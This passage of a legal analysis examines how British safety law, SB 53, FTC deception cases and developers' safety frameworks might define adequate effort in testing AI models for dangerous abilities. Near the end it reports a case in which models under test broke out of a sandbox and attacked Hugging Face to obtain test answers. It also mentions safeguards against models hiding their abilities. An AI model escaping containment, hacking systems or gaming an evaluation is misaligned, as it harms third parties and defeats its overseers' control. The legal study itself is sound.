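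Suppose the developer in the running example also reported a score on a public programming benchmark at launch. For the benchmark, six engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and the software around the model, gave it the debugging program, and allowed ten attempts at each problem. For the hacking test, one engineer spent two days, used a standard prompt without the debugging program, and allowed one attempt. The two tests require similar skills and were run on the same model. The developer treated the benchmark as J&J treated Velys, and the hacking test as J&J treated iPlatform.

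This comparison avoids some of the difficulties in other areas of law. A court would not have to identify the most advanced research or wait for official guidance, because it could learn from the developer's own records which techniques the developer knew and could afford. The comparison also largely solves the problem of secret methods. A laboratory that uses an unpublished technique to raise its launch scores can hardly say that the technique was unavailable for its danger tests. Under the Code's rule on matching expected tools, a company that sells its model with a debugging program should already be testing the model with such a program.

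Total spending is a poor measure of comparable effort, since a biology test may need expensive experts while a programming test mostly needs computing time. Danger tests may also require work that a launch doesn't, such as removing a model's refusals. Comparing techniques and persistence makes more sense. If the engineers kept trying new prompts until the benchmark score stopped rising, one can ask why the hacking team stopped after the first prompt.

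A developer could fairly object to copying every trick behind its launch scores, on the grounds that those scores are advertising. Its engineers may have tuned the model to the quirks of one benchmark, and similar tuning on a hacking test could exaggerate the danger. But that is not a reason for testers to leave out extra attempts or ordinary tools that a real attacker would use.

A more serious weakness is that a company that puts little effort into its launch scores would have little to match, so it would pass an inward-facing test even with poor danger tests. A court would therefore need to compare it with similar developers as well. J&J had also agreed to be measured by its own practice, and no AI developer has agreed to that by becoming subject to Article 55. Under the Act, the comparison would be evidence of what the developer could do, and a regulator would still have to show that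 the law required the developer to do it.

### Promises between two parties

All these duties came from bargains. Auris's shareholders accepted a smaller upfront payment in return for J&J's promise of effort, and the Commission agreed to pay AstraZeneca €336 million towards its initial costs. A judge interpreting such a clause tries to work out what the two sides agreed, often using their drafts and negotiations. The Code's promise of "best efforts" on forecasting did not come from a comparable bargain.

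A contract can impose a stricter duty than the general law does. J&J had to treat iPlatform as a priority product because Auris had insisted on it before agreeing to sell. It would be hard to argue that every developer owes the public the same level of effort merely because one company promised it to another.

It can also make the duty more lenient. Falstaff could consider its own profits because the seller had chosen to deal with a business and could have demanded stricter terms. A hospital patient who dies after a criminal uses an AI model never had the chance to demand terms from the developer. If the developer had promised a business customer that it would test the model carefully, the patient's family usually could not sue on that contract, because neither they nor the patient was a party to it.

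## The view that testing may stop when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk

British safety law lets a company stop adding precautions once the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A developer under the same duty would have to run a further test unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it might reveal. The contract cases also allow a company to consider its costs, but they don't establish how much weight those costs carry. British regulators have given rough figures for what counts as grossly disproportionate.

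### The coal mine case

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when an unsupported section of an underground roadway gave way. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), an owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so had not been "reasonably practicable".

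Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble, and is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, quotes the further condition that the owner must do this weighing before the accident. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost carries, in a passage that the pipeline operators' association UKOPA reproduces in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

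A developer that allowed one attempt per task because nobody had considered allowing more would struggle to defend that limit under this test. If it had considered ten attempts and rejected them, it could at least give its reasons. Time and trouble count as well as money, so those reasons could include the delay to its release.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" central to British safety law. Employers must protect their workers, and other people affected by their business, to that extent, and breaking this duty is a crime. Regulators usually speak of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means essentially the same thing.

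### More demanding than an even balance

The best-known American test of this kind gives cost and risk equal weight. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the tugboat radio case, compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution would reduce the probability of an accident but not eliminate it, P is the size of the reduction.

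British law in effect multiplies the expected harm, P × L, by a disproportion factor, D, which is greater than one. A company may leave out a precaution only if its cost, B, is greater than D × P × L. If a test costs €2 million and would avert €1 million of expected harm, a developer could skip it under Hand's formula, but a British regulator using a factor of 3 would expect the developer to run it.

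*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that companies should adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously not be.

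### How regulators apply the test

HSE inspectors usually begin by comparing a company's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, rather than with a calculation. A company may use a different method if it can show that it works at least as well, but it cannot use a cost calculation to justify falling below good practice.

Good practice is a lower standard than the highest anyone has reached. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a stricter precaution just because a few employers have adopted it. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a 2025 guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says that "best practice" goes beyond what the law requires. The EU Code's standard for elicitation, the state of the art, is higher than best practice.

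New technologies often have little established good practice. In those cases, HSE expects a company to follow whatever guidance exists, consider what else it could do, and do it unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Inspectors can often settle this by common sense, because the precaution is either cheap and useful or expensive and nearly useless. They use formal cost-benefit analysis mainly for serious hazards where the answer is unclear, and even then it is only one part of the company's case.

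UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, lets a company count only those costs of a precaution that are necessary and that the company itself bears. The company must subtract any money the precaution saves. It also cannot count postponed production as lost. If engineers' work on a platform delays oil production, the company can count interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil left in the field.

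By the same reasoning, a developer that delayed a launch by a month could not count the whole month's revenue as a cost if most customers would sign up later. It could count sales permanently lost to a competitor. It would also have to consider whether testers could work while other staff prepared the launch, just as a factory following the checklist would have to consider doing safety work during a planned shutdown.

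ONR also ignores whether a company can afford a precaution, and holds companies of every size to the same standard. Under British safety law, a start-up with a dangerous model would therefore get no allowance for having less money than its rivals. Contract law is more lenient on this point, since it did not require Falstaff to bankrupt itself to sell Ballantine beer.

### The disproportion factors

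The courts have given no authoritative guidance on when disproportion becomes gross, and HSE has no formula for it. The figures regulators use come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high. HSE's published principles and ONR's 2025 guide still give these numbers.

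*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn circular from HSE's division for major industrial hazards, used a similar scale. It set the factor at 1 or 2 at the least for risks almost low enough for society to accept without further action, and at 10 or more for risks on the verge of being intolerable. The UKOPA checklist, by contrast, describes a factor above 10 as unlikely even for an explosion that would kill 20 people. A factor of 10 is therefore common for the gravest risks, but it is not a legal maximum.

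Both regulators say that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, so using a high factor and spending heavily do not make such a risk acceptable. If a model posed an intolerable risk, the developer could not release it merely because further testing would be too expensive.

### A worked example

Suppose extra testing would cost €2 million and has a 1% chance of revealing a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed. If the model has the ability and nobody discovers it, there is a 5% chance that it will cause €1 billion of harm. If discovering the ability always prevents the harm, the expected benefit of the testing is 1% × 5% × €1 billion, or €500,000. The testing therefore costs four times its expected benefit.

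The table shows the most the developer would have to spend at different disproportion factors, and how that amount changes if the chance of revealing a missed ability is only 0.1%.

| Disproportion factor | Spending limit at a 1% chance | Spending limit at a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hand's even balance) | €500,000 | €50,000 |
| 3 | €1.5 million | €150,000 |
| 10 | €5 million | €500,000 |

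If the chance is 1%, the developer has to pay for the €2 million test at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 3. The test becomes compulsory once the chance reaches 0.4% at a factor of 10, or about 1.3% at a factor of 3.

A regulator might choose a factor of 10 because the harm to the public would be a billion euros, or a lower factor because the overall chance of that harm is only 1 in 2,000 even on the higher estimate. Reducing the first probability can therefore help the developer both by shrinking the expected benefit and by supporting a smaller factor.

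The assumption that discovery always prevents the harm also favours testing, because safeguards may fail and criminals may use another company's model. At a factor of 10 and a 1% chance, the developer would still have to run the test if discovery prevented the harm at least 40% of the time.

Many improvements in elicitation cost far less than €2 million. Suppose each attempt at a hacking task costs €20 in computing time. Allowing ten attempts instead of one at 100 tasks would cost at most another €18,000. If the potential harm is the same, then even at a factor of 3 the developer would have to pay for the extra attempts if the chance of their revealing a missed ability was more than about one in 8,000. A score of 15 from single attempts could hardly justify confidence that the chance was lower than that.

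The same arithmetic can justify stopping. Once the model has completed more than half of the tasks, the developer's policy requires strict safeguards, and further attempts at those tasks would not change that. If the score is low and has stopped rising despite new prompts, tools and training, another week of work is less likely to reveal anything, so its expected benefit falls. But a good reason to skip a three-month study does not by itself justify skipping a one-week version, because ONR expects companies to consider partial measures too.

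### When nobody knows the probabilities

Engineers can use records of thousands of valves to estimate how often one fails. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so both the 1% and the 5% in the example are close to guesses. A developer that prefers not to test could choose 0.1% instead of 1%, and a regulator would struggle to prove that figure wrong.

An example in the UKOPA checklist shows how much depends on such an estimate. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 240, and analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 per year. At HSE's values for deaths and injuries, eliminating the danger for the plant's 25-year life has an expected benefit of only £8,200. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company need not spend more than about £82,000. If the explosion were actually 100 times as likely as the analysts estimated, the limit would be about £8.2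 million.

HSE's guidance gives a partial answer by making uncertainty count against the company that wants to stop. UKOPA notes that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious value, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to leave out a precaution. According to HSE's circular, estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

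This would change the results in the table. With a 1% chance and a factor of 3, the €2 million test costs only a third more than the limit. With a 0.1% chance and a factor of 10, it costs four times the limit. If the true chance could be ten times higher than the developer's estimate, neither calculation is a safe basis for refusing to test.

Taken too far, this would mean that testing never ended, because anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to justify more tests even if it is very unlikely. HSE rejects the idea that companies must take every possible precaution, however theoretical. Its circular on major hazards called for precaution where evidence, or a plausible account of cause and effect, suggested serious harm. A model that already completes some hacking tasks would meet that condition, but one that cannot write a working program probably would not.

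Developers can also use evidence to estimate the first probability. They can check how often more thorough elicitation changed the result for their earlier models, or run a small pilot to see whether the score rises. If two more attempts per task raise the score from 15 to 40, an estimate of 0.1% is no longer credible. The chance that a missed ability will lead to a catastrophe is much harder to estimate because it depends on what criminals decide to do and on who else could stop them.

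Defenders of the method can reply that it is useful even without reliable numbers, because the developer has to justify stopping. ONR treats the test as mainly a matter of reasoned argument and reduces it to two questions: what more could the company do, and why should it not do it? British law also requires the company to prove its answer. A developer would have to list the techniques it had left out and give a reason for each, and having already reached a low score would not be a good reason.

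This reply is partly convincing. A duty to give reasons would expose a developer that skipped a cheap and obvious step, which is probably the most common failing. It would help less when two careful experts disagree about whether another month of testing is worthwhile. Nuclear companies have the same difficulty despite decades of practice. The UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry* acknowledges their complaint that it can be hard to work out what the test requires and to prove that they have met it.

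### The European Commission's challenge to the British wording

It is uncertain whether EU safety law accepts this kind of reasoning. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble says safety should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. The European Commission sued Britain in 2005, arguing that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers avoid responsibility when precautions were too expensive. Britain replied that the defence was narrow and that its courts judged employers objectively, without regard to their finances.

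The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive does not make employers liable for accidents regardless of fault. It also found that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the employer's duty required, and so had not shown that the British wording fell short of it.

The Court decided that the Commission had failed to prove its case, but it did not approve the weighing of costs. The European Trade Union Confederation nevertheless took the judgment to mean that financial considerations can limit an employer's duty, as ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007) reported on the day of the ruling. *The Oracle has spoken* (Stewart, 2007) concludes that the ruling left open how courts should read "reasonably practicable" in the many British regulations that implement European directives. Ireland had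 already kept the phrase but redefined it to fit the directive's narrow exception for unforeseeable and exceptional events.

Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, did address cost. He agreed that the Commission should lose, but thought that an employer's duty depends on whether eliminating or reducing a risk is technically feasible. McDonald quotes his view that a cost-benefit analysis is not permissible under a system that puts the individual worker before the business, even if the analysis would rarely favour the employer. His opinion does not bind any court. If courts applied it to AI testing, a developer could refuse a further test only if the test was impossible or would reveal nothing.

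Trade union researchers had made a similar criticism a few months before the judgment. ETUI-REHS's *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive* describes *Latimer v AEC* (1953), in which an employer kept a factory open although a film of oil had made the floor slippery. The employer was not at fault, because closing the factory would have cost a great deal compared with the risk of a fall. The result would have been different if the danger had been a fire. The employer saved money while the workers bore the risk. Similarly, an AI developer that skips a test saves its cost, while the public bears the risk of an undetected ability.

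### Reading the AI Act through the British principle

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), nevertheless argues that the Act's rules for high-risk systems put the British ALARP principle into practice, so that providers must reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. On this reading, the "state of the art" shows what is reasonably practicable at a given time. As methods improve, providers can do more at a reasonable cost, so they are allowed to leave less risk in place.

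The Act's text gives limited support to this attractive account of why the standard rises over time. The Act does not mention gross disproportion. Teichmann relies partly on provisions that require providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" or "as far as possible", and treats the second phrase as equivalent to ALARP. But these phrases could just as well mean that cost does not excuse a failure to reduce risk. Asquith distinguished what is reasonably practicable from what is physically possible, and Mengozzi preferred a test of technical feasibility to the British test.

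Teichmann also writes about high-risk systems, which need only follow the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. Article 55 omits those two words, so even a court that accepted Teichmann's argument might not extend it to elicitation.

### Whether the Code lets a developer plead cost

The EU Code's elicitation rule does not mention cost, and its recital on proportionality ties the level of scrutiny to the risk, not to how the risk compares with the cost. If two tests address equally serious risks and one costs ten times as much, the recital gives no reason to skip the expensive one. The Code also requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate staff and computing power, so a signatory could not set a small budget and then stop testing because the money ran out.

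A developer could still appeal to proportionality, a general principle of EU law that limits what public authorities may demand. Britain relied on that principle in the workplace safety case to argue that the 1989 directive did not require employers to guarantee a risk-free workplace. If the Commission fined a company for omitting a €2 million test with an expected benefit of €50,000, the company would have a serious argument. The argument would be much weaker if the company had failed to meet one of the Code's minimum requirements, such as the requirement that testers match the abilities of the misusers in the risk scenario.

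Cost most plausibly matters in deciding how far to go beyond those minimum requirements. It could also help a developer choose between two techniques that work equally well. HSE similarly treats good practice as the minimum and weighs costs only when deciding what more a company should do.

A developer that finds more testing too expensive can instead assume that the model has the dangerous ability and add the strict safeguards that a high score would have triggered. It would still have to evaluate the model, but the safeguards would reduce the harm that a missed ability could cause, and therefore the expected benefit of further tests. A developer that rejected both the €2 million test and the safeguards would have to explain why each cost too much.

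## The view that developers should be held to what they promised

California's SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own level of testing and penalizes it for falling short. A court that took this approach would compare the developer's published framework with its test records. It would not need to establish what scientists knew, what rivals did or how valuable another test would have been. In the running example, the developer broke its promise because it committed to five attempts per task in its framework and its testers allowed one. Keeping that promise would probably have changed the outcome, since the model would complete about 56 of the 100 tasks with five attempts at each, enough to trigger the developer's strict safeguards.

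If the framework had promised only one attempt, the same test would have complied with it, regardless of the university group's better method.

### What SB 53 punishes

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The law also bars any developer of a frontier model from making such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller company that makes such a statement about its models' risks breaks the law but owes nothing under that section.

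For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU AI Act. But SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that skipped four of the five attempts it promised at each of 100 tasks might have committed one violation or many.

The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that gave its model one attempt per task and then announced that it could hardly hack might sincerely believe this, but a court would still have to decide whether the belief was reasonable. The court would then have to consider how well the developer had tested the model, which raises the same questions as in the other areas of law. The exception also covers only statements, and nothing in SB 53 excuses a developer that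 failed to follow its own framework because it honestly misunderstood it.

A developer can't avoid all this by keeping quiet. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A report that the model completed 15 tasks could well mislead readers if it omitted the limit of one attempt, especially if the company's staff knew that repeated attempts raised the score. The developer may redact trade secrets, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

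Outsiders rarely see test records, so the law also relies on employees. It protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

### Why a legislature might let developers choose

California first considered a stricter law. SB 1047 would have prohibited the use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe to act, but he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that he signed SB 53 the following year only after its sponsor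 softened it to overcome industry resistance.

The approach has better reasons behind it than industry resistance. Developers know more about elicitation than legislators do, and they can rewrite a framework in a week when a new technique appears. A company that wrote its own standard would struggle to claim that it had no warning of what the law required. Disputes should also be cheaper to resolve, because counting attempts in a log is easier than asking rival experts to define the forefront of research. Publishing the frameworks also lets customers, journalists and other developers compare what each company has promised.

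But a developer that can raise its standard in a week can also lower it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It doesn't require the justification to be good or anyone to approve the change. The developer in the example could have cut the number of attempts from five to one before the test began.

### Broken promises about data security

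The idea of holding companies to their own words is much older than SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

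In the early 2000s the FTC began to apply this ban to promises about data security. The drug company Eli Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take Prozac, an antidepressant, and its privacy policy promised to protect their information. In June 2001 an employee sent subscribers a message that displayed all 669 recipients' email addresses. In its complaint, which Lilly settled in 2002, the FTC treated the promise of confidentiality as implying reasonable precautions. It alleged that, besides exposing the addresses, Lilly had not properly trained the employee or tested the program internally before using it.

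Microsoft settled a similar complaint that year over Passport, a service that stored people's passwords and payment details. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had exaggerated the service's security, although nobody had shown that an intruder had broken in. Under deception law, unlike product liability law, a developer that falsely claims to have tested its model thoroughly can be liable even if the model never hurts anyone.

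More specific promises made the FTC's job easier. The clothing company Guess told website customers that it kept their data encrypted at all times, and an attacker then read credit card numbers in plain text. Henry Schein, which sold software to dentists, advertised encryption that met industry standards. The FTC alleged that the product used a weaker method than NIST recommended, and the company paid $250,000 to settle in 2016. Henry Schein had in effect promised to meet a published technical specification when it used the phrase "industry standard". A developer that promised "industry-standard elicitation" in its framework would make a similar commitment, but a court would have no equally precise specification to consult.

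These settlements show what the FTC will allege and what companies will accept, but not how a judge would rule. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Twitter accepted such an order in 2011 after hackers took control of accounts, and paid $150 million in 2022 for using phone numbers collected for security to target advertisements. In *LabMD v FTC*, where the FTC relied on unfairness rather than a broken promise, an appeals court threw out its order as too vague.

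The FTC's rules on advertising come closer to setting a level of testing. Since the 1970s, the FTC has required companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. The evidence required depends on the claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of further evidence and what experts consider adequate. A company that claims a particular kind of proof must have it. So "our testing found no serious hacking ability" would need better support than one attempt per task, and "our exhaustive testing found none" would need much more. A developer that makes no public promise about elicitation still makes a claim that requires a reasonable basis when it publishes a reassuring result.

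### Nike and statements about a company's own conduct

Companies publish safety claims in blog posts, policy papers and open letters as well as in advertisements. The California Supreme Court considered whether consumer law applies to such statements in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In the late 1990s, critics accused factories that made Nike's shoes in Asia of underpaying workers and exposing them to dangerous chemicals. Nike denied the accusations in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike, claiming the statements were false advertising and unfair competition.

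Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that the constitutional right to free speech protected it. The court disagreed by four votes to three. Justice Kennard reasoned that Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations to likely customers in order to sell its products. Speech of that kind gets no protection if it is false or misleading. The court did not decide whether Nike's statements were untrue. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without a ruling. The parties settled in 2003, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to a workplace monitoring group.

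A statement about how a developer tests its models is also a factual claim about its own operations. If business customers read the framework when choosing a supplier, they resemble the universities that bought Nike's sportswear. The argument is weaker for a technical paper written for other researchers, and weaker still for an executive's predictions about AI in general. The narrow vote suggests that a developer would have a respectable defence if it made the statement in response to critics.

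Kasky sued on behalf of the public and claimed no loss of his own, but California voters limited such suits in 2004. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must now show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Public prosecutors, including the Attorney General, don't have to show such a loss.

### Which promises are firm enough to enforce

European consumer law is more precise about which promises count. Article 6(2)(b) of the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers traders that tell consumers they follow a code of conduct and then break it. Breaking the code is misleading only if the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified" and the breach is likely to affect a consumer's decision.

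The directive would probably cover few failures of elicitation. It protects consumers, who seldom choose a chatbot because of how its maker tested its ability to hack. Its definition of a code of conduct also fits the EU Code, which several companies have signed, better than a framework one company wrote for itself. But its test of whether a promise is firm and verifiable is a good way to sort developers' promises.

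The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a vague promise. The company "seeks" to equip a model with "appropriate" scaffolding and other additions, so that its evaluations are more likely to cover the systems people will build with the model. This fails the directive's test because seeking is an aspiration, and no record could prove that the scaffolding was inappropriate unless the framework defined "appropriate". A regulator could perhaps establish a breach if the testers had used no scaffolding at all.

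OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 falls in between. It describes evaluations "intended" to approximate the full capability that a relevant adversary could extract, with the model on its most capable settings, hardly any refusals, and the best scaffolds presently available. The intention is hard to disprove, but an investigator could verify much of the method, including which settings the testers used and how often the model refused. Whether the scaffolds were the "best" available is easier to dispute, although the scaffold behind the developer's launch scores would again be a useful comparison.

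The firmest of the three promises is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions used during 2025. It states that Anthropic "will", at a minimum, carry out basic further training so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses as little as possible. The word "will" makes the commitment definite, and training records would show whether Anthropic kept it. People could still argue over what counts as "basic", but a developer that did no such training would clearly have broken this promise.

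None of these sentences specifies a number of attempts. A developer could keep Anthropic's promise about further training and still allow only one attempt per task. OpenAI's sentence would rule that out only if a court treated its stated aim as a commitment. Companies also revise these documents often, so a court would have to use the version that applied when the developer ran the test. Even the most specific of them is much less precise than Guess's promise to encrypt data at all times.

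### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 depended on how an unclear sentence was read. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The company's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

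OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release.

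Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they also tend to read penalty laws narrowly, which would favour OpenAI, although SB 53 requires them to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so an honest misreading might reduce the penalty but not excuse the violation.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute still depends on how well its tests elicited the model's abilities. The company said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If a promise takes effect only when a test produces a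 high score, a developer whose test is weak can avoid the obligation without technically breaking the promise. SB 53 does little to prevent this unless the framework also commits the developer to a good test.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

### Florida's suit and the attempt to halt development

Florida's case against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, concerns broader assurances. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy while knowing of its dangers. The state objects to messages reassuring parents about teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and to advertisements that recommended it for running a farm or managing one's health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. It also alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged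 suicide and helped mass shooters. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and notes that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation.

By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded to those suits in October by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

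Some of the statements Florida relies on would fail the directive's test. OpenAI's description of safety as core to its mission is an aspiration, and American courts usually treat such general praise as "puffery" that nobody should take literally. A definite claim about what parental controls do is easier to prove or disprove. A ruling on how the company advertised a chatbot would still give little guidance on how thoroughly to test a model for hacking ability. Florida's negligence and strict liability claims could bring in evidence about testing, as in any American product case.

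On 12 November, a coalition of consumer and online safety groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups include Public Citizen, and the defendants include Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

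This stretches the idea of holding companies to their word quite far. An executive who warns that AI is dangerous has not promised to stop building it, and the warning is arguably the opposite of a deception. The groups can instead argue that it is unfair to expose the public to a danger the companies acknowledge, but that claim doesn't depend on a promise. They must also show that they lost money or property. SB 53 would not help them much, since only the Attorney General can seek its penalties.

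### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over tests that got out of control. In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and KQED reports that it had switched off their safety filters to get an accurate result. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed test environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

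According to California's figures, reported in EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack of about 17,600 actions.

California mainly accuses OpenAI of breaking its assurances. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight. He alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost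 control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. His first point has some support in testimony to Congress, noted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But common practice is a poor answer to a charge of deception, because if OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise was false even if its rivals' monitoring was also weak.

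California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, the two laws cited on the complaint's title page, rather than bringing an SB 53 enforcement action. It seeks the penalty of $2,500 per violation available under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, which lets the state use it to pursue breaches of other statutes, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. In the complaint's introduction, however, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking "internal policies" and misleading the public, not of violating its SB 53 framework.

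The older law may also be more powerful. Its penalty is $2,500, compared with $1 million under the newer law, but courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares, also lets a judge order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests.

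SB 53's reporting duty did not clearly apply to the attack. According to KQED, developers must report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is a little narrower than that, because it covers evaluations designed to bring out deceptive behaviour towards the developer, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. The state would still have had to show deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

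California's case is mainly about whether OpenAI contained and monitored its tests, not whether the tests were thorough enough. The tests were thorough in one respect, because OpenAI had switched off the filters. The complaint criticises the company for deliberately removing protections, although the EU Code expects testers to deal with refusals. The complaint and the Code are compatible if developers may remove a model's refusals only in an environment that can contain the model. A judgment that treated the removal itself as wrongful would discourage good elicitation.

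One of the suits over the same attack does not depend on promises. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group also cites a statute, in force since January, that stops developers from pleading that an AI caused harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

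### Whether the law rewards vague promises

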